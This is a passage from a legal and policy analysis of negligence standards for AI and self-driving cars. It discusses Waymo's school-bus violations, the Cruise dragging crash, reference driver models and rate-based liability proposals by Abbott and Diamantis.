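The professional standard for doctors and lawyers defers much more to custom. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) considers whether AI developers should have the same protection. In Choi's view, an occupation should qualify if its work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, serious harm is unavoidable even with competent work, and society cannot do without the service.

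Choi finds that AI development largely meets the first two conditions. Much of it follows established mathematics, but developers rely on trial and error to choose learning methods, settings and data. But AI had not yet become an essential service, so Choi favoured strict liability for the time being. Later, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on basic practices, and the professional standard where they do not. People use AI far more now than when Choi wrote, which weakens the argument that it is not essential, at least for some services.

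Rebecca Crootof's review in Jotwell shows how much the choice between the reasonable person standard and a professional standard could matter. In March 2023 OpenAI published a list of harms that its model might cause and described its attempts to reduce them. A jury applying the reasonable person standard could find those attempts inadequate. Under the professional standard, OpenAI could argue that it had met the profession's custom because it had done more than most of its competitors. Crootof also worries that judges would set a precedent using vague terms such as "essential", and suggests that different standards could apply to different parts of the work.

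Deferring to custom seems premature for non-human errors. If no developer looked for a particular kind of failure, every developer would meet the professional standard, and the victims would have no claim in negligence. Doctors have had generations to learn which of their customs hurt patients, but customs in AI development are much newer, and the companies that follow them may never hear about the harm.

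### Technical standards and published frameworks

Technical standards guide courts more precisely than custom does, but they rarely decide a case. Hurwitz and Lu place AI in a "pre-standard" phase, in which organisations are writing standards before they have much experience of accidents. Many standards for railways and cars followed accidents. Courts may therefore hesitate to rely on AI standards until engineers use them.

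A standard can still be useful evidence. In Benavides v. Tesla, the claimants tried to exclude an industry classification of driving automation, but the judge let Tesla use it to show the jury that its system required constant supervision by the driver. ISO 21448 could similarly help a claimant. It asks carmakers to search for unknown hazards and estimate the remaining risk, so a carmaker that did neither would struggle to claim that such work was impractical. Doing both would give it evidence of care, but a jury could still think that it had accepted too much risk.

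*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat the safeguards built into an AI system as evidence of the care its developer took. This evidence would help more if the system plainly lacked a safeguard, such as a way to stop safely, than if the safeguards existed but did not detect the danger, as may have happened in Phoenix.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish their own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If a developer publishes a precaution and then skips it, a claimant could argue that the developer knew about the danger and considered the precaution feasible. American courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence but seldom treat breaking one as negligence in itself, because that would penalise companies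 for setting themselves strict rules.

These frameworks may have little to do with everyday errors. The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could comply without mentioning the kind of mistake that injures one patient or passenger.

### Waymo and the school buses

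In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm until the signals end. In autumn 2025 Waymo's taxis repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. Software released on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and make the car drive on.

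People also pass stopped school buses, but the reason in this case was unusual. An attentive driver would hardly stop for a bus and then drive past its stop arm to avoid being in its way.

Most of Waymo's fleet received the new software in mid-September. The company's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then carried on. The gradual release had not exposed the problem, perhaps because the first cars to get the software met few school buses. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that violations had become more frequent and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent correction on 30 October, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and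 no collisions.

People outside the company found part of the evidence. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after media coverage of a taxi in Atlanta that had driven around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the district's drivers had not reported any violations, but the video showed 20 since the school year began in August. If any of them happened before the new software was in use, the software cannot be the whole explanation.

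The correction did not end the violations. On 24 November, a week after Waymo finished installing it, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed the company about 19 incidents in Austin. The official asked whether Waymo had stopped operating when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend the service and said the correction had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By late January the Austin count had reached 23, and the district said violations had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

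In one attempt to solve the problem, Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven school buses of different makes. The official who supplied the buses told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, opened its own inquiry in January 2026 and later added an incident from 25 March.

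On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That suggests improvement, but citations depend on somebody noticing the violation, and many violations would probably go unrecorded where buses have no cameras.

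### When a strange failure becomes a known one

Nobody could sue Waymo for negligence over these violations without an injury. But if one of its taxis had hit a child, the strength of the family's claim would depend heavily on when the collision happened.

On 22 September the family would have had to show that Waymo tested its August software badly. School buses are a familiar hazard, and any competent developer would test for them. It is harder to say whether Waymo should have repeated those tests after changing how its software predicted other road users' behaviour. It may have done so and seen no violations. A careful developer would know that changing one part of a learned system can alter its behaviour elsewhere, so repeating the important tests before each release seems a reasonable precaution.

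By the end of October, Waymo knew the cause. Its engineers needed time to write and check a correction, since a hasty one could create new dangers. But Waymo did not need a correction to keep its cars away from school buses. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, lists several alternatives in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, including stopping the service during school travel hours, putting safety drivers in the cars, and using the online systems that track some school buses. Waymo could have begun any of these before it understood why the cars were driving on.

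A failure should therefore count as known once the developer has good reason to expect it to happen again, even if nobody can explain it. The developer should then consider limiting the system's use, and should repair the system after finding the cause. Waymo had little chance to do either in Phoenix, where the collisions were two minutes apart, but it had weeks in Austin.

One violation might not require a shutdown. A large fleet produces odd events all the time, and a company that withdrew its cars after each one could hardly operate. Withdrawing them also sends some passengers back to human drivers. But pausing for a few hours on school days is a modest burden compared with the possible death of a child. After the violations continued in late November, Waymo would have found it hard to justify relying on the software correction alone.

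American law limits what the maker of an ordinary product must do after selling it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller that learns of a danger may have to warn customers, but generally has to recall the product only if the government orders it. A seller that voluntarily recalls a product must do so with reasonable care. These limits should matter less for Waymo, because it owns its taxis and sends them out every day. A court can judge each day's operation by what the company knew that morning. The same applies to a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers. A developer that has let people download the model cannot recall the copies. A hospital that learns of a dangerous error in a program can stop using it for the affected patients without waiting for the developer.

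Waymo might answer that later violations had different causes and so were new failures. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one that clearly did have a different cause. At about 7:55 on 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. If the taxi had injured a child, the family would have had a much more conventional claim, because a person had made the mistake and vicarious liability could apply. Waymo also already had reason to check how well its assistants recognised school bus signals.

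Waymo could not excuse its taxi by pointing out that five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, since all five apparently broke the law too. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars passed school buses illegally perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but Waymo says its cars do better than people.

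## Judging the machine against a careful human

The cameras on the Austin school buses recorded what Waymo's taxis did, but not why the software drove on or what Waymo had tested. An injured child's family would have to find out both to sue Waymo for careless development. They wouldn't need to if a court judged the driving itself, as courts do with human drivers.

### The computer driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) ask legislatures to create a legal category called the computer driver. William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman is the engineer who suggested how Waymo could have kept its taxis away from school buses. Under their legal fiction, a court would treat driving software as a driver who can be negligent, and the manufacturer would pay for the harm caused by the software's negligent driving.

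Under the test Koopman and Widen (2023) set out in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the computer driver is negligent if its behaviour does not "imitate or exceed" the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The court applies the test to one accident at a time and compares the computer driver with a reasonable driver, not an average one. If the software did what a careful person would have done, the manufacturer is not liable for the driving, however bad the result.

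The fiction fills the gap that vicarious liability leaves by making a company answer for its software's driving much as it would for a chauffeur's, without making the software a legal person. The other rules of negligence stay the same, so a manufacturer can still argue that the victim was careless too, or that another driver should bear part of the loss. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, so Widen and Koopman also want the new category to keep driving software under state law when it does a driver's job.

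Cars driven partly by a computer and partly by a person need extra rules. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman distinguish four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and specify who has primary responsibility when control passes from the computer to the person. Under their proposal, a court could not find the human driver contributorily negligent during part of the handover, so a manufacturer could no longer blame someone who had only just looked up from a book.

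### Why non-human errors are the easy cases

Suppose the passenger with the broken wrist in Phoenix could sue on this basis. A video of the collision would probably be enough to prove breach, because any juror who drives knows that a careful person would have slowed down for a pickup in the lane. Neither Waymo's explanation about towing angles nor its reply that such encounters are exceptionally rare would matter, since the court would ask what a driver should have seen, regardless of what an engineer should have anticipated.

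Causation also becomes easier to prove. The ten victims of the company that skipped its tests could all lose, because none could show that testing would probably have prevented their own injury. Under the computer driver rule, each victim compares the software with a careful person rather than with better-tested software. If a careful person would have avoided all ten accidents, all ten victims win.

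The rule is therefore harsher on manufacturers than the word "negligence" suggests. Even if a company tested its software as thoroughly as anyone could, it would still pay for every injury caused by an error that no attentive driver would make. It would be liable because the driving was at fault, even if the company itself was not. Employers are already liable in this way when a well-trained, well-supervised driver has a careless moment.

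The hard questions are the ones that are also hard with human drivers, such as whether a careful person would have expected a cyclist to swerve. A crash in San Francisco raised both an easy question and a hard one.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

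Two firms investigated for the companies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The firm left the safety of the cars to people with engineering expertise. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines, counting from the moment the taxi hit her:

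| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The taxi is approaching at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands it to brake and steer. |
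| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again. |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

The dragging is the easy part to judge. The taxi's software had wrongly registered a side impact and tried to pull over. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and a front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. The taxi eventually stopped because it detected a problem with its own movement, not because it recognised a person. Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". That sentence is close to a finding of breach under Koopman and Widen's test, and it is more persuasive because it comes from a consultancy working for the company's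 side.

Nobody needs to understand the software to reach that conclusion, but a claim about Cruise's engineering would have been more complicated. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found had contributed: the taxi misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. But Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so Cruise could have argued that everything had worked as designed. Cruise staff also called it unrealistic to expect the taxi to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and one used the phrase "insane hypothetical". In a claim about the driving, neither argument would excuse moving off with someone under the car.

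The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Few people could have reacted in the 0.78 seconds that remained. But the Nissan had hit her in plain view about two seconds before that, and a careful driver who saw someone struck in the next lane might already have been braking. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Koopman points out that the taxi sped up while she was crossing its lane, which he considers inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. Many human drivers do the same, though a jury could find them careless for it.

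Koopman's sharpest criticism is that Exponent kept changing what it compared the taxi to. It treated the taxi as a highly skilled robot when it accelerated towards the crosswalk, as an immature one when it lost track of the woman, and as a reasonable human when it braked too late. A fixed test would prevent this. However, Koopman relies on the same two reports, and parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted.

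A jury would then have had to divide the loss. The Nissan's driver had caused the first injuries and fled, and the woman had crossed against the signal. Doctors would have had to estimate how much the dragging worsened her injuries. No jury divided the loss, and Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that she received a settlement of roughly $10 million and that GM closed Cruise in December 2024.

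### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar comparison for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves on public roads. To guide these decisions, the government must publish safety principles that aim for a level of safety equal to, or higher than, that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The principles do not determine who gets compensation, since a vehicle's insurer already has to pay for accidents the vehicle causes while driving itself.

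The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the detailed rules have taken longer. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, contains ten draft principles. Self-driving vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government planned to consult separately on how it would authorise vehicles.

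The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low for machines that never get tired. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that careful and competent drivers are already better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also wanted to match a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark. It expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

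It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce statistically reliable figures, and the government has to decide whether to let a vehicle onto the road before collision counts are available. Officials would instead look for careful behaviour in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads. British driving-test officials have already adapted their examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on a similar assessment, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

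Errors no human would make are a problem for any test modelled on a driving exam. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and assumes that someone who handles junctions and roundabouts well will also stop for a pickup on a tow truck. That assumption is safe for people, but the Phoenix taxis could probably have passed the same exam. The government recognises that automated vehicles may behave differently from people and bring different risks. It also suggests that officials could use the principles after a collision to decide whether the driving met the standard and whether to impose a penalty. Such an inquiry would resemble Koopman and Widen's, and would catch a bizarre error more reliably than the original approval would.

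### Building the careful driver in software

Jurors in an ordinary trial imagine a careful driver. Engineers who want to test thousands of situations need a version of that driver they can run on a computer, called a reference driver model. Waymo's best-known model is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict here is a situation in which somebody must brake or swerve urgently to avoid a crash.

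NIEON has two parts. The first estimates when an attentive person would react, and the second simulates the braking and steering that follow. The estimated reaction time varies between events, because how fast people respond depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. The engineers fitted the first part to records of crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had been looking at the road.

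Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared NIEON with Waymo's software. All four researchers worked for Waymo. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and put the simulated Waymo car in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 36 of these simulations, a crash was potentially avoidable. The Waymo car stayed out of trouble in 20 of them without any emergency manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early. In the other 16, the results were:

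| | Waymo software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is small, although the Waymo software also had the lower injury risk in every simulated conflict. NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, because Scanlon and colleagues describe it as a consistently attentive driver that "does not exist in the human population". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) also presents it as a higher benchmark than real drivers, because it leaves out the human errors that most often contribute to crashes.

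NIEON also depends on the system it tests. It takes over only once a conflict has begun and starts with the Waymo car's speed and position at that moment, so if the car was going too fast, the model is too. The comparison therefore measures reactions, not whether a careful driver would have been in that position.

The study is also of little use for judging non-human errors, because people had caused every crash in it. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated vehicles may get into conflicts of their own. They suggest using such a model to assess whether somebody's action in a real crash was reasonable, which is close to what a court would want. For Phoenix, an engineer could put NIEON in the taxi's place and see whether it stopped for the pickup, but the answer is obvious to almost anyone without a simulation.

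In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor to NIEON called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which it had developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how a driver forms expectations about other road users, revises them as the situation changes, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids the conflict, which addresses NIEON's main weakness. Because people don't have to label each case by hand, engineers could apply ReD to thousands of scenarios.

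Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, which is almost the same wording as the British Act, but that does not make ReD the legal standard. A model fitted to human behaviour can show how attentive people tend to respond, but how much caution the law should require near a school is partly a question of values.

### The Santa Monica collision

A collision about five months before Waymo announced ReD shows why the model's starting speed matters. At about 8:30 on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi was passing a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and ran into the road from in front of it, hidden by a large SUV. The taxi braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

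Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the taxi slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replied that a careful person would have been driving more cautiously before the child appeared. Waymo's claim seemed to him to follow NIEON's approach, which measures what happens after the danger becomes visible. A child emerging from between cars at drop-off time is not unusual. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) quotes his comparison with human drivers, among whom the young have quicker reflexes but the old have much better safety records.

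The published speeds allow a rough check. Braking distance increases with the square of speed. If the taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph in the space it had, equally hard braking in the same space would have brought it to a complete stop from a speed *v*, where:

*v*² = 17² − 6² = 253, so *v* ≈ 16 mph

A taxi travelling at 15 mph would probably have stopped just short of the girl, though this calculation assumes even braking and uses rounded speeds. The speed limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet before the crash site, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), but 25 mph at the site itself. A person with the slower reactions in Waymo's model would have had to drive slower than 15 mph to stop in time.

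Waymo's figure can therefore support the conclusion that, once the girl appeared, the taxi braked sooner than an attentive person would have, but it cannot show that 17 mph was a careful speed there. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the taxi used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March, did not give a probable cause.

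The girl's lawyers would also point out that Waymo built the taxi and the model, ran the simulation and chose which results to publish. Peer review of the model does not check the inputs for a particular crash. Missy Cummings, a former government adviser on vehicle safety, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before she came into view. Outside researchers can now test ReD because Waymo has released its research code, but the licence is non-commercial, so a claimant's paid expert might need Waymo's permission to use it.

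The dragging in San Francisco involved a non-human error, but any error in the Santa Monica collision may have been one that people make too, since human drivers also go too fast past schools. The careful driver is still the right comparator, but a jury would have to argue about what that driver would have done, and a simulation could not settle that question.

### Reasonableness as a design target

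Developers could also use the comparison before anyone gets hurt. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes that researchers make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal when they build and test models. Researchers usually count mistakes, but Rane argues that the type matters too. A reasonable mistake is one that other people can understand, work around and contain. For example, drivers can allow for a car that is slow to move off at a green light, but not for one that sets off with someone underneath it.

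Rane also argues from the haystack case that an AI system's known tendency to behave erratically should not excuse its developer, just as Menlove's poor judgment did not excuse him. As an American counterpart to the exploding lamp in Hughes, Rane cites United Novelty Co. v. Daniels (1949), in which a company was liable for a gasoline explosion even though a burning rat had set it off.

Making reasonableness a design target would change what developers measure. A test that scores a pedestrian missed in fog the same as one missed in daylight doesn't capture the difference Rane cares about. A developer could instead give extra weight to errors no human would make. Rane does not provide such a score and doubts that anyone could define reasonableness numerically for every situation in advance. Waymo's reference drivers suggest that a partial definition is possible for a narrow task, after years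 of research on how people perform it.

What counts as reasonable also varies from place to place. Rane imagines a system, built in an American laboratory, that watches for poachers in African national parks but cannot tell poachers from farmers protecting their livestock. The British draft principles deal with a milder version of the problem by requiring comparisons with human drivers to use data representative of unimpaired, law-abiding drivers in Britain.

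### Too lenient, too harsh, or no human to compare

Comparing a machine with a careful human may set the standard too low. In San Francisco, the taxi could have avoided the first impact by braking within a fraction of a second, which most people cannot do. If a jury decided that no careful person would have avoided the impact, Cruise would owe nothing for it under the computer driver rule, even though better software would have avoided hitting the woman.

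Courts have some room to raise the standard. American negligence law already lets a jury consider a defendant's exceptional skills, so it can expect a racing driver to use their ability to control a skid. A court could treat a machine's faster reactions and all-round sensors the same way. The victim could also bring a separate claim that the developer carelessly failed to use the machine's capabilities. And judges have already raised the human standard so far for motorists that, in Goudkamp's view, it comes close to liability regardless of fault. But the test's main advantage is that jurors can judge a careful person's conduct from their own experience, which they could no longer do if they had to imagine that person with radar.

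The opposite complaint is that the rule penalizes systems that are safer overall. A self-driving taxi fleet might prevent many crashes that people would have caused but cause one that no person would, and the court would consider only that one. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would compare rates of harm instead.

This complaint is weaker because losing a negligence case normally means paying compensation, not taking the cars off the road. A human driver with a clean thirty-year record still has to compensate someone she injures by running a red light, and few people consider that unfair to good drivers. A fleet that injures fewer people should face fewer claims, so it can remain cheaper to insure than the drivers it replaces. The advantage could shrink if juries awarded more against large companies than against individuals, or if one gruesome accident frightened customers away.

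Koopman and Widen would apply both measures. In their view, an acceptably safe vehicle must reduce harm overall, avoid negligent driving, and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet could halve total injuries, for example, while hitting more children. Judging each crash separately gives the people harmed by such a shift a claim, even when total injuries fall. But it does little for someone who would have been safer if cautious regulators had approved the fleet sooner.

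The third objection has no good answer, because the comparison needs a person who does the task, and some AI systems do tasks that no person does. The law has a century of decisions about drivers, and radiologists and lawyers can serve as comparators for software that reads scans or drafts briefs. But no person can find tumours from patterns of pixels that human eyes cannot perceive, or watch every connection on a large computer network at once. If a court asks what a careful person would have done with those pixels, either there is no answer or the person would have found nothing, which would excuse almost any mistake.

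Rane accepts that people sometimes want AI because it finds solutions that humans would not, as in Go or in predicting the shapes of proteins. Rane would exempt such systems from the standard while they stay within those confined uses, and apply it once they affect the public. That works for a home robot, because people can judge how it behaves in a kitchen, but not for a program that recommends a cancer drug based on a correlation no doctor has ever seen. A careful doctor's conduct provides a comparison only for how the hospital used the recommendation, not for how the program arrived at it.

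## Judging the machine by its rate of harm

A hospital can count how many patients a program misdiagnoses and compare that with the number its doctors misdiagnosed before, even when the program does something no person can do, such as finding tumours in patterns of pixels that people cannot see. The count does not depend on how the program works, and an injury counts the same whether the mistake that caused it was bizarre or ordinary.

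### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that tort law discourages people from replacing dangerous drivers with safer machines. A human driver who causes a crash is liable only if careless, but the supplier of a self-driving car is probably strictly liable for the same crash. Abbott may overstate the difference, since American product liability is now close to negligence.

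To show why adoption matters, Abbott imagines two cars that each travel 10 billion miles. The car with a human driver kills one person per 100 million miles and the computer-driven car kills one per billion miles, so together they kill 110 people. Making the computer ten times safer would cut the total to 101, while replacing the human driver with a second copy of the existing computer would cut it to 20.

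Abbott therefore proposes a two-step rule. The manufacturer must first prove that its system is, more likely than not, safer on average than a person. A manufacturer that can't prove this remains strictly liable. Otherwise, the court asks whether the computer's conduct in the accident was negligent, regardless of how well the company designed it. Claimants can challenge the manufacturer's proof with data from actual driving. For example, if a manufacturer predicted one death per 200 million miles and its cars cause one per 50 million, it becomes strictly liable again.

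A machine's overall rate of harm determines whether the negligence rule applies, but the outcome of a case depends on how the machine behaved in that case. Suppose a self-driving car has fewer collisions than people overall but hits white cars more often. Abbott would still give its manufacturer the benefit of the negligence rule because the car has fewer collisions in total. But the owner of a white car would win if a careful driver would have avoided the collision. Abbott expects the same result when a diagnostic program that generally outperforms doctors misses a lung cancer that a doctor should have found. Waymo's good record would not have protected it from a claim by a passenger injured in Phoenix.

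Abbott also wants courts to judge people against computers once computers are safer and people can practicably use them, a position he repeats in *Reasonable Robots* (2020). Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 mph, who cannot stop in time. Under his standard, the driver would be liable if a computer driving the same model of car would have stopped in about 100 feet.

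Non-human errors are a problem for this part of the proposal. A person who drove into the towed pickup could point out that two driverless taxis had hit it too. Abbott says that a malfunctioning computer is not a reasonable one, which would defeat that excuse. But a court needs an independent standard of good driving to call the taxis' behaviour a malfunction, and the obvious source is a careful human.

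Abbott would eventually have courts compare computers with one another. A court judging a self-driving Audi, for example, could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo stops. The standard could be the customary, average or safest technology. If it were the customary technology, a failure common to every manufacturer's cars would count as reasonable.

Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, observed that several scholars had proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard without explaining how to apply it. In earlier work, Chagal-Feferkorn had pointed out that different tort rules apply to the same wrong diagnosis depending on whether a doctor or a program made it, an anomaly that such a standard should remove. The 2021 article concludes that reasonableness generally suits self-learning algorithms, and proposes a version that allows for the differences between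 human and algorithmic decisions.

Those differences include weaknesses as well as strengths. Allowing for the weaknesses could excuse the Phoenix collisions, so a reasonable algorithm standard needs to limit which weaknesses it allows for.

### Diamantis's moving bar

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) judges an AI only by how often it causes harm. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI with people asks too little of it, and that comparing it with other AIs is often impossible because too few exist. Under Diamantis's test, an AI is therefore negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined group of people and AIs that do the same thing.

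Suppose people drive 900 million miles a year and injure three people per million miles, while AIs drive 100 million miles and injure one per million. The bar is the combined rate:

(900 × 3 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 2.8 injuries per million miles

A new AI that injures 2.5 people per million miles passes, provided it drives too little to change the averages. Some years later, people and AIs each drive 500 million miles, at the same rates as before:

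(500 × 3 + 500 × 1) / 1,000 = 2.0 injuries per million miles

The same AI now fails the standard, although neither it nor anyone else has become more dangerous. Diamantis considers this an advantage, because the standard for AI becomes stricter as better systems spread.

Diamantis also claims that the test encourages companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. Whether it does depends on which drivers the new AI replaces. In the later year, an AI with a rate of 2.5 would prevent injuries if it replaced human drivers but cause additional injuries if it replaced other AIs. The bar of 2.0 is exactly right only if the new AI replaces human and AI driving in proportion to the miles each group drives.

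In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepted the proposal's harshest consequence, that a company owes nothing for a death caused by a malfunctioning self-driving car if that model causes fewer accidents than the baseline. A company whose AI causes more accidents than the baseline pays for the accidents the AI causes.

With the bar at 2.8, a company with a harm rate of 2.7 pays nobody its AI injures, while a company at 2.9 pays everyone. The company at 2.7 therefore has a strong reason to undercount injuries. Liability would give a company far below the bar little reason to correct a strange fault that seldom hurts anyone, until the bar fell close to its own rate.

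The test also needs a clearly defined activity and a way to measure how much of it people do, such as miles for driving. A general-purpose agent might answer email in the morning and change a hospital's surgical list in the afternoon, so a court would have to decide which humans do the same thing before it could calculate a threshold.

### When deaths fall but the victims change

In 2017, Germany's government ethics commission on automated driving made licensing conditional on a favourable comparison with human drivers. Engineers call this condition positive risk balance, meaning that automation must cause no more harm overall than the drivers it replaces. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept the condition as necessary but give two hypothetical cases to show that it is not sufficient. In one, self-driving cars halve total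 deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, they cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a self-driving car rolled through a stop sign.

Koopman and Widen admit that real figures are unlikely to be this neat, but the school bus case shows how the proposals differ. Under Diamantis's test, the manufacturer passes and the children's families receive nothing. The manufacturer also passes the first step of Abbott's test, but the families would probably win at the second, because a careful driver stops for a school bus.

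The children in this example are subject to risk transfer, in which a technology lowers total harm but raises it for some identifiable group. Koopman and Widen list road workers, cyclists, people with disabilities and people with darker skin among the groups to protect. A 2020 European Commission report likewise recommended that no category of road user face more danger than before, even if total harm falls.

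A regulator can check whether a machine has shifted risk onto one group of people by calculating a separate rate for each group. Waymo publishes some of these rates. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance, its taxis had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. These figures give no sign that Waymo has shifted risk onto any of the three groups. But they don't include a separate rate for children near school buses, which Waymo's taxis repeatedly passed illegally.

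Nobody can publish a rate for every group, and some groups are noticed only after a failure. Before December 2023, for example, nobody had a reason to keep a separate count for people in towed pickups. Small groups also have few injuries, so their rates are unreliable.

For errors no human would make, the result of a rate-based test depends heavily on how narrowly the court defines the situation. Careful people almost never drive into a pickup in plain view, so if the court considers only that situation, almost any collision puts the machine above the careful human rate. Measured over all driving, the same collision barely changes a good average. The narrower the category, the closer a rate-based test comes to the question of what a careful person would have done.

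### Failures that a whole fleet shares

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but one software flaw can affect a whole fleet on the same day. Koopman and Widen mention that a faulty update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could cause many severe crashes at once. If no such event happened last year, a low rate of harm for that year is weak evidence about the risk of one.

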